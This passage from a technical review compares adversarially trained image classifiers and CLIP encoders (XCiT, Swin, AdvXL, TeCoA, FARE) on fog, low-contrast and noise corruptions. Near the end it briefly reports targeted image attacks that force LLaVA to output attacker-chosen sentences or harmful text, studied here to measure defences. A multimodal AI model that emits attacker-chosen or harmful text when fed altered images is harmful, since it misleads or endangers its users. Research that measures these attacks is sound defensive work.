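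The explanation has several weaknesses. Ordinary training also uses only images with the spectrum of photographs, so it is unclear why training on slightly perturbed versions of them should make a network so much worse on unusual spectra. Some results are also the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Edge drawings and phase-scrambled pictures have clearly different spectra from photographs, but adversarial training raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on edge drawings from 23.8% to 25.6% and on phase-scrambled pictures from 49.1% to 53.4%. The transformer's accuracy fell on both.

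The third problem is how Gavrikov and colleagues measured the spectrum of the contrast set. Lowering contrast doesn't change the mix of frequencies in a picture, but their method can make it appear to, because they took the logarithm of each frequency's power before rescaling the curves to equal totals. Suppose a coarse wave has a log power (base 10) of 10 and a fine wave has 5, so their shares of the total are 67% and 33%. Cutting contrast to a tenth divides both powers by 100, which lowers the logarithms by 2, to 8 and 3. The shares become 73% and 27%, although the ratio between the two powers hasn't changed. This step could account for at least part of the spectral difference they found for contrast.

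They acknowledge that the frequency view doesn't explain all their findings. For the shape results, they keep the older idea that robust networks become less sensitive to high frequencies. The distance explanation fits the loss on noise better than the Fourier account does, unless the reduced contrast of the noise pictures caused that loss.

### Corruption averages for 55 ImageNet models

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) covers more architectures and comes closer to matched pairs. Its benchmark, ARES-Bench, includes 55 ImageNet models. Liu and colleagues trained many of the robust ones themselves at 4/255, and their recipe for the transformers includes RandAugment, colour changes and blending pairs of images. They report only an average score for ImageNet-C, without separate scores for fog, contrast or noise.

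The table shows five of the architectures, with ordinary training first in each cell. Lower mCE is better. The last column gives the average width of the narrowest low-pass filter through which a network still classifies an image correctly. A smaller number means the network needs less fine detail.

| | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Low-pass width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 / 66.1 | 76.7 / 84.7 | 32.1 / 22.8 |
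| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 / 77.1 | 46.8 / 61.2 | 28.1 / 22.5 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 / 76.8 | 54.4 / 60.7 | 28.1 / 21.6 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 / 73.4 | 65.7 / 63.4 | 28.5 / 21.3 |
| XCiT-S | 82.4 / 73.3 | 49.9 / 71.5 | 28.3 / 23.8 |

All the robust models, including the transformers, need less fine detail. This confirms the shift towards low frequencies in architectures that nobody had tested in 2019. The shift is about the same size in Swin-B and ViT-B, but mCE got worse for one and better for the other, so the shift alone doesn't determine a model's overall performance on corruptions.

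ViT-B is the only architecture in the table that improves with adversarial training. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples act as data augmentation for it, because a plain vision transformer has few built-in assumptions about images. The ordinary ViT-B used as the baseline is also weak. Its clean accuracy of 75.8% is about four points below that of the ordinary ViT-B/16 that Herrmann and colleagues trained on the same dataset. Their model had an mCE of 52.5, much better than the robust ViT-B's 63.4.

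The gap also gives an idea of how much resistance to attack raises mCE. PixelAT, which uses the same budget but keeps clean images in the training mix and isn't designed for resistance, lowered the mCE of Herrmann and colleagues' ViT-B/16 to 47.7. The training recipes differ in other ways, so the clean images don't account for all of the 16-point difference.

XCiT-S has the largest increase in mCE in the table, but its ordinary model is probably deeper than its robust one. The parameter counts that Liu and colleagues list for XCiT are about 1.7 times those that Gavrikov and colleagues give for the robust versions. Comparing robust models with each other avoids this problem. The robust XCiT-M12 and the robust Swin-S are about the same size and have similar clean accuracies (74.1% and 75.8%), but XCiT-M12 has an mCE of 69.8 and Swin-S 62.9. XCiT may therefore be an unfavourable example of a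 robust transformer, and its loss of 51 points on contrast may overstate what a Swin would lose.

The Swin's average can't show how much accuracy it lost on contrast, because a large loss on one corruption may barely change the average. In Gavrikov and colleagues' tests, the ResNet-50's mean accuracy over all the altered sets fell only from 54.5% to 53.1%, even though its accuracy on contrast fell by 54 points.

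ARES-Bench reports average accuracy at each severity. The robust models' accuracy falls more slowly at high severities, and Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives some protection against severe corruption. They attribute this to the models' reliance on shape, since severe corruption destroys texture first. But in the 2019 CIFAR-10 figures, the fog and contrast penalties grew with severity. The two results are compatible because ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, and gains on those could outweigh growing losses on fog and contrast in the average.

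The robust Swins were trained with RandAugment, so their contrast scores would help separate the effect of adversarial training from that of missing augmentation. If a robust Swin also lost 50 points on contrast, light augmentation would be an unlikely cause of the XCiT's drop.

### Attacks on foggy and low-contrast images

"Robustness under fog" can mean either plain accuracy on foggy images, the measure behind the fog penalty, or accuracy on foggy images that an attacker has also perturbed. Li and colleagues measured both for 706 models, nearly all of them adversarially trained, but their main results concern accuracy under attack.

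On CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8/255, accuracy under attack was on average 30 points lower on foggy images than on clean ones, and 32 points lower on low-contrast images. The average drop was only 12 points for impulse noise, 9 for Gaussian noise and 8 for shot noise. The order looks the same as the 2019 pattern.

Some of the drop on contrast is unavoidable, however. If x′ = m + c(x − m) is the faded image and δ is the attacker's change, then

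$$x' + \delta = m + c\left(\left(x + \frac{\delta}{c}\right) - m\right)$$

Changing the faded image by δ is therefore the same as changing the original by δ/c and then fading it. At the strongest CIFAR-10-C setting, where c is 0.15, a budget of 8/255 on the faded image corresponds to about 53/255 on the original. Even a classifier that undid the contrast loss perfectly would face a far stronger attack. The same argument applies to fog, which also fades the photograph, but not to noise, which doesn't fade it.

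A large drop in accuracy under attack therefore doesn't establish a loss of plain accuracy. It matters for other purposes, such as judging whether a defended camera system would still be hard to fool in fog. ImageNet models look unlikely to meet that standard. Li and colleagues fitted a line across their robust ImageNet models and found a slope of roughly 0.1 for fog, meaning that ten more points of accuracy under attack on clean images come with about one more point under attack on foggy images.

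They also found that, among CIFAR-10 models trained against L2 attacks, a linear fit on clean accuracy explains 98% of the variation in plain accuracy on brightness, 88% on fog and 79% on contrast. Robust models with the same clean accuracy can therefore differ noticeably on contrast, so measuring clean accuracy doesn't replace testing on contrast.

The benchmark plots how far the robust models' plain accuracy drops from its clean level on each corruption. Calculating the excess penalty also requires the drop for matched ordinary models, which Li and colleagues didn't train alongside the robust ones.

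### Averages for other robust transformers

Li and colleagues' ImageNet table covers robust transformers from several groups, including those from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* by Singh, Croce and Hein (2023). Some of the models from that paper replace the transformer's usual division into patches with a few convolutional layers, called a convolutional stem. All the models in the table below were trained against L-infinity attacks of 4/255.

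| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Changed data | Clean, under attack | Changed data, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, Liu and colleagues | 78.9 | 45.8 | 59.8 | 23.6 |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 76.3 | 44.7 | 54.9 | 21.8 |
| ViT-B, Singh and colleagues | 73.0 | 42.4 | 48.3 | 20.4 |
| ViT-B, Liu and colleagues | 72.8 | 39.9 | 45.9 | 18.0 |
| XCiT-L12, Debenedetti and colleagues | 73.8 | 38.1 | 47.9 | 15.8 |
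| XCiT-M12, Debenedetti and colleagues | 74.0 | 37.0 | 45.8 | 14.7 |

"Changed data" is an even less direct measure of fog performance than mCE. Half of it is the average over the 15 corruptions and half is the average over four sets of new photographs and artworks, so fog counts for one thirtieth of the total. The table shows that robust transformers with almost the same clean accuracy can score differently on changed data. The plain ViT-B from Singh and colleagues is slightly less accurate than XCiT-L12 on clean images but more than four points more accurate on changed data. The two ViT-B models, which have nearly equal clean accuracy, differ by 2.5 points on changed data. These differences are another reason to be careful about treating the XCiT contrast scores as typical.

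RobustBench keeps separate leaderboards for corruptions and for attacks, and very different models do well on each. Li and colleagues attacked two leading entries from the CIFAR-10 corruption leaderboard. CARD-Deck, which ranked first, had 83.5% accuracy on changed data but 1.0% under attack on clean images. An entry from Kireev and colleagues had 80.3% and 0.1%, while a standard adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 64.6% and 49.4%. High rankings on the corruption leaderboard therefore don't show how well a model that resists attacks performs on fog.

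RobustBench also looked for a relationship between performance on clean and changed data. According to the OODRobustBench project page, that analysis covered three kinds of change and 39 CIFAR-10 models, all ResNets or wider versions of them. Its results can't be applied to transformers on full-size photographs.

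## Adversarial training at web scale and in vision-language encoders (2022 to 2026)

The robust XCiT that lost half its accuracy on low-contrast pictures was trained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs. Collections of web images are hundreds of times larger and presumably include many hazy, dim and washed-out pictures. AdvXL uses adversarial training on such a collection from the start. TeCoA and FARE instead take a model already trained normally on web images and fine-tune it on a smaller dataset to resist attacks. The main results for all three cover clean and attacked images, so most of the evidence on fog and contrast is indirect.

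### AdvXL

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers with up to one billion parameters, about five times as many as the largest earlier robust models. They trained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21K (13 million images), and two collections of captioned web images, LAION-400M (400 million) and DataComp-1B (1.3 billion).

Web images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL builds on CLIP, a pair of networks trained together on 400 million captioned images. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its text encoder does the same for a caption. Training makes the embeddings of matching pairs similar. AdvXL freezes a pretrained CLIP-style text encoder and trains a new image encoder. The adversary perturbs each picture to weaken its match with its own caption, and the image encoder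 learns to keep that match stronger than the picture's match with other captions in the batch.

Strong attacks on a billion full-size images would take a great deal of computation, so the training has two stages. By default, the long first stage uses images shrunk to 112 pixels on a side and a one-step attack. The much shorter second stage uses 224-pixel images and a three-step attack. In a trial on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, shrinking the first-stage images cut computation by 75% but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on clean images and 2.0 points under attack.

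For their largest model, ViT-g/14, Wang and colleagues list 5.12 billion training samples at 84 pixels, 38.4 million at 224 (30 passes over ImageNet) and 6.4 million at 336 (5 passes). The model classifies 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, the latter 11.4 points above the previous record. The accuracy figures for the released models cover clean images and attacks under three norms, but not fog, contrast or noise.

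High clean accuracy doesn't rule out a fog penalty, as Mao and colleagues found with their ResNet-50. Measuring the penalty for AdvXL would require comparing its fog score with that of a matched ordinary model trained on the same schedule of image sizes. An 84-pixel image can show at most 42 cycles across the picture, compared with 112 at 224 pixels, so more than 99% of the samples for ViT-g/14 lack the finest detail, with or without an adversary. Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter removed detail in a similar way and lowered accuracy on fog and contrast, although AdvXL's final training on full-size images may undo some of the effect of the smaller ones.

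### What TeCoA and FARE hold fixed

CLIP can classify pictures without training on a list of classes, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. If φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder and $t_k$ the text for class k, the score for that class is

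$$f_k(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big)$$

where the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction.

CLIP is as easy to attack as other ordinary models. Chengzhi Mao and four co-authors introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) to fix this. It applies the usual min-max training to CLIP's class scores:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x,y) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x+\delta)}}$$

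TeCoA freezes the text encoder and trains only the image encoder, as *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) shows explicitly in its version of the formula. Training moves the embedding of each attacked image towards the fixed text embedding of its correct training class.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses. The loss involves only the names of the training classes, so fine-tuning can distort how the encoder represents everything else. The cosine also ignores an embedding's length, which can drift freely, although other systems built on CLIP use it. Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor text:

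$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is the original CLIP image encoder. FARE trains the encoder to embed every attacked version of a training image close to the clean image's original embedding, which stays fixed.

This makes FARE unusually suitable for a matched comparison. With a perturbation budget of zero, its loss is the distance from the original CLIP encoder, which is already zero for CLIP itself, so FARE without an adversary would leave CLIP unchanged. TeCoA with a budget of zero would still train CLIP on labelled images, so it should be compared with a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same clean images.

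### Accuracy after fine-tuning

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP on ImageNet for two epochs, with ten attack steps and budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. They tested it on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, including sketches of ImageNet objects and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, on attacked images in the second column and unattacked images in the others.

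| | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | Average of 13 other datasets | Sketches | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 59.6 | 62.6 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 58.4 | 26.1 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 59.7 | 25.4 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 22.5 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 56.7 | 18.3 |

Schlarmann and colleagues don't test these encoders on ImageNet-C or on fog, contrast or noise separately, but their clean results would make such a test easy to interpret. FARE at 2/255 has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP, so nearly all of any accuracy difference on ImageNet-C fog would be an excess penalty. TeCoA at 2/255 is five points more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet because its training used ImageNet labels, so it could match CLIP's raw accuracy on fog and still have lost some tolerance of fog.

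Accuracy on unfamiliar images depends heavily on what the images look like. FARE at 2/255 lost no accuracy on sketches but lost 37 points on satellite images. Sketches are mostly dark lines on white paper, so the sketch result isn't evidence about low-contrast images. The satellite result shows that fine-tuning on ImageNet can harm a model in ways that ImageNet accuracy doesn't reveal, but satellite images differ from photographs in many ways besides contrast.

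A result for one TeCoA encoder may not apply to another, even at the same budget. The original recipe used two attack steps and ten epochs. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) adopted the later recipe of ten steps and two epochs after confirming that it works better. With a smaller CLIP model and a budget of 1/255, Schlarmann and colleagues found that the original TeCoA encoder scored 54.6% on clean ImageNet images and their own version scored 70.3%. A 16-point difference due to the training recipe could easily hide a fog penalty or be mistaken for one.

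### How much of the loss comes from the adversary

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny ImageNet, once with clean images, which is the control needed to evaluate TeCoA, and once with each adversarial method at a budget of 1/255. They tested the encoders on 16 other datasets.

| Clean accuracy (%) | Average of 16 datasets | ImageNet | Satellite images |
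|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.5 | 59.7 | 42.6 |
| Fine-tuned on clean images | 55.8 | 54.2 | 27.6 |
| TeCoA | 40.3 | 34.9 | 16.6 |
| FARE | 51.0 | 48.8 | 21.9 |

Fine-tuning on clean images lowered average accuracy by about 6 points, and TeCoA lowered it by 21. This suggests that roughly a quarter of TeCoA's drop comes from training on a narrow dataset and the rest from adversarial training. On satellite images, the narrow dataset accounts for more than half of the drop, but those scores are erratic. Adding random noise to the satellite images raised CLIP's accuracy by almost 11 points.

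A robust CLIP encoder could lose accuracy on fog or contrast because of the adversarial perturbations used in training or because of fine-tuning itself. If an encoder fine-tuned on clean images lost as much accuracy on fog as TeCoA, the perturbations would not explain the loss. When Xing and colleagues raised the perturbation budget to 4/255, average clean accuracy fell by another five points for both TeCoA and FARE, but they did not test fog or contrast.

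### Lower sensitivity to small pixel changes

Xing and colleagues also measured how far an image's embedding moves when they add random noise:

$$\tau = \frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}$$

The noise n changes each pixel value by a random amount within a fixed limit. On clean images from the 16 datasets, adversarial fine-tuning reduced τ by orders of magnitude. FARE kept more of CLIP's sensitivity than TeCoA did. Fine-tuning on clean images also reduced sensitivity somewhat. Xing and colleagues believe that this lower sensitivity is the main reason the fine-tuned encoders resist attacks, and that it also makes them worse at representing subtle differences between images.

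This resembles the faint-signal explanation of the contrast penalty, which holds that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences. The connection can be made more exact. Let u be a uniform picture in the average colour of a photograph x. A faded version of the photograph is u + c(x − u), where c is the contrast factor. If the encoder behaves roughly linearly near u, CLIP's preference for class A over class B is proportional to

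$$\langle \phi(u),\, d\rangle + c\,\langle J(x-u),\, d\rangle$$

where d is the difference between the two classes' text embeddings, each scaled to length 1, and J describes how strongly the image embedding responds to small changes near u. The first term is the encoder's preference when it sees only the average colour. The second is the contribution of the picture itself, which has to outweigh any wrong preference in the first.

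Halving J has the same effect on this expression as halving c. An encoder with half the sensitivity would therefore respond to ImageNet-C contrast at severity 4 (c = 0.1) the same way the original encoder responds at severity 5 (c = 0.05). If the fine-tuned encoders were less sensitive to every kind of difference near a uniform image, they would do worse at low contrast.

The measurements of τ don't establish that condition. Xing and colleagues used random noise, but the differences between a faded dog and a faded cat are organised shapes. An encoder could be insensitive to noise and still respond to shapes. The fine-tuned encoders must do this to some extent, because they still classify many clean photographs correctly. The measurements also describe the encoder's behaviour near ordinary photographs, and its sensitivity near a uniform picture could be quite different. Fog adds a large cloud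 pattern, so it differs even more from the conditions tested.

Lower sensitivity to noise doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on noisy images. When Xing and colleagues added random changes of up to 4/255 to ImageNet pictures, the original CLIP's accuracy fell only from 59.7% to 59.3%, so a less sensitive encoder had almost no lost accuracy to recover. Noise of that strength has a standard deviation of about 0.009, compared with 0.08 for the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The result therefore doesn't show whether the encoders gain accuracy on the benchmark's much stronger noise.

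### Robust encoders in multimodal language models

Many models that answer questions about pictures use CLIP as their image encoder. LLaVA, for example, feeds CLIP's output to a language model. Because FARE keeps embeddings close to the originals, Schlarmann and colleagues could replace CLIP in LLaVA without retraining anything else. Targeted attacks at 4/255 always made LLaVA produce a sentence chosen by the attacker when it used the original encoder, but never when it used an encoder trained with TeCoA or FARE at 4/255.

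On unattacked images, adversarial training hurt performance most on questions about text. With FARE at 4/255, LLaVA kept 92% of its original score on general questions about images and 89% on captions, but only 74% on questions about text in images. With TeCoA at 4/255, the figures were 85%, 76% and 56%. Letters consist of thin strokes, so this fits the Fourier account, in which adversarial training shifts models away from fine detail. The support is weak, because questions about text were also the hardest of these tasks for the original LLaVA.

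*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares a wider range of encoders in LLaVA, including CLIP, FARE, two large AdvXL models and Sim-CLIP. Sim-CLIP is another method that fine-tunes CLIP against attacks while keeping its embeddings close to the originals. The study's aims and methods cover attacks, including those that use altered images to draw out harmful text, but not natural corruptions such as fog.

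Before building the full models, Malik and colleagues tested how well each robust encoder aligned with CLIP. They learned a linear map from the encoder's output to CLIP's embeddings, then measured zero-shot classification under a weak attack of 1/255. The AdvXL encoders did well across many datasets, and much better than robust models trained only on ImageNet. In LLaVA, the large adversarially pretrained encoders beat the fine-tuned CLIP encoders under strong attacks by an average of 28 points on the captioning score and 11.7 points on question answering. Unlike TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP, these encoders went through LLaVA's normal training together with the language model, which may explain part of the gain.

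Adversarially training the whole of LLaVA made results worse on both clean and attacked images when it started from ordinary CLIP, but further improved resistance to attack when it started from a robust encoder. As with matched dropout in PyramidAT, the same adversary can help or hurt depending on the rest of the training.

### Broad pretraining and narrow fine-tuning

Broad pretraining may include enough images with poor visibility to offset the harm that adversarial training does to these models' performance on fog and low contrast. Alternatively, adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet may erase what the models learned from those images.

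Malik and colleagues' comparison of encoders is the best evidence that broad training data helps. The AdvXL models kept broad abilities even though their training ended with adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, so a narrow final stage doesn't necessarily remove abilities learned earlier. But those models are also much larger than the ImageNet-only ones, and the comparison measured accuracy under attack on ordinary datasets. Zimmerli and colleagues found that the CLIP models they tested failed more often under contrast changes than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so broad data doesn't guarantee tolerance of low contrast.

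Breadth may also help AdvXL more than TeCoA or FARE because AdvXL's adversarial training data probably includes many naturally faded pictures, so the model can learn to recognise them under attack. TeCoA and FARE train on such pictures only if the fine-tuning set contains them. Even then, the faint-signal problem limits what FARE can preserve. If two faded photographs both lie within the budget of the same uniform picture, FARE's loss requires that picture's embedding to match CLIP's original embeddings of both photographs, which is possible only if those two embeddings are the same. Few photographs are flat enough for this to apply to the whole picture, even at ImageNet-C's strongest contrast setting, but parts of many are.

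The clean-image results favour the second expectation for TeCoA and FARE. CLIP was originally trained on about 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, and FARE's two epochs on ImageNet add about 2.6 million. This brief fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy under attack at 4/255 from zero to 33.3%, and lowered average clean accuracy on the other datasets by 12 points, so it can clearly change what the encoder learned from web data. Given this, the XCiT's loss on low-contrast pictures and the lower pixel sensitivity, these encoders probably lose some accuracy on low-contrast images too. The evidence for a similar loss on fog is weaker, because none of it involves anything like the cloud pattern.

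Existing models would allow a direct test of both expectations. Running CLIP and the two FARE encoders on ImageNet-C would measure the penalty at 2/255 and 4/255, with CLIP as an almost ideal control. For AdvXL, Malik and colleagues also use versions that stopped after web-scale adversarial pretraining, before ImageNet fine-tuning. Comparing fog and contrast accuracy before and after fine-tuning would show whether fine-tuning removes the tolerance.
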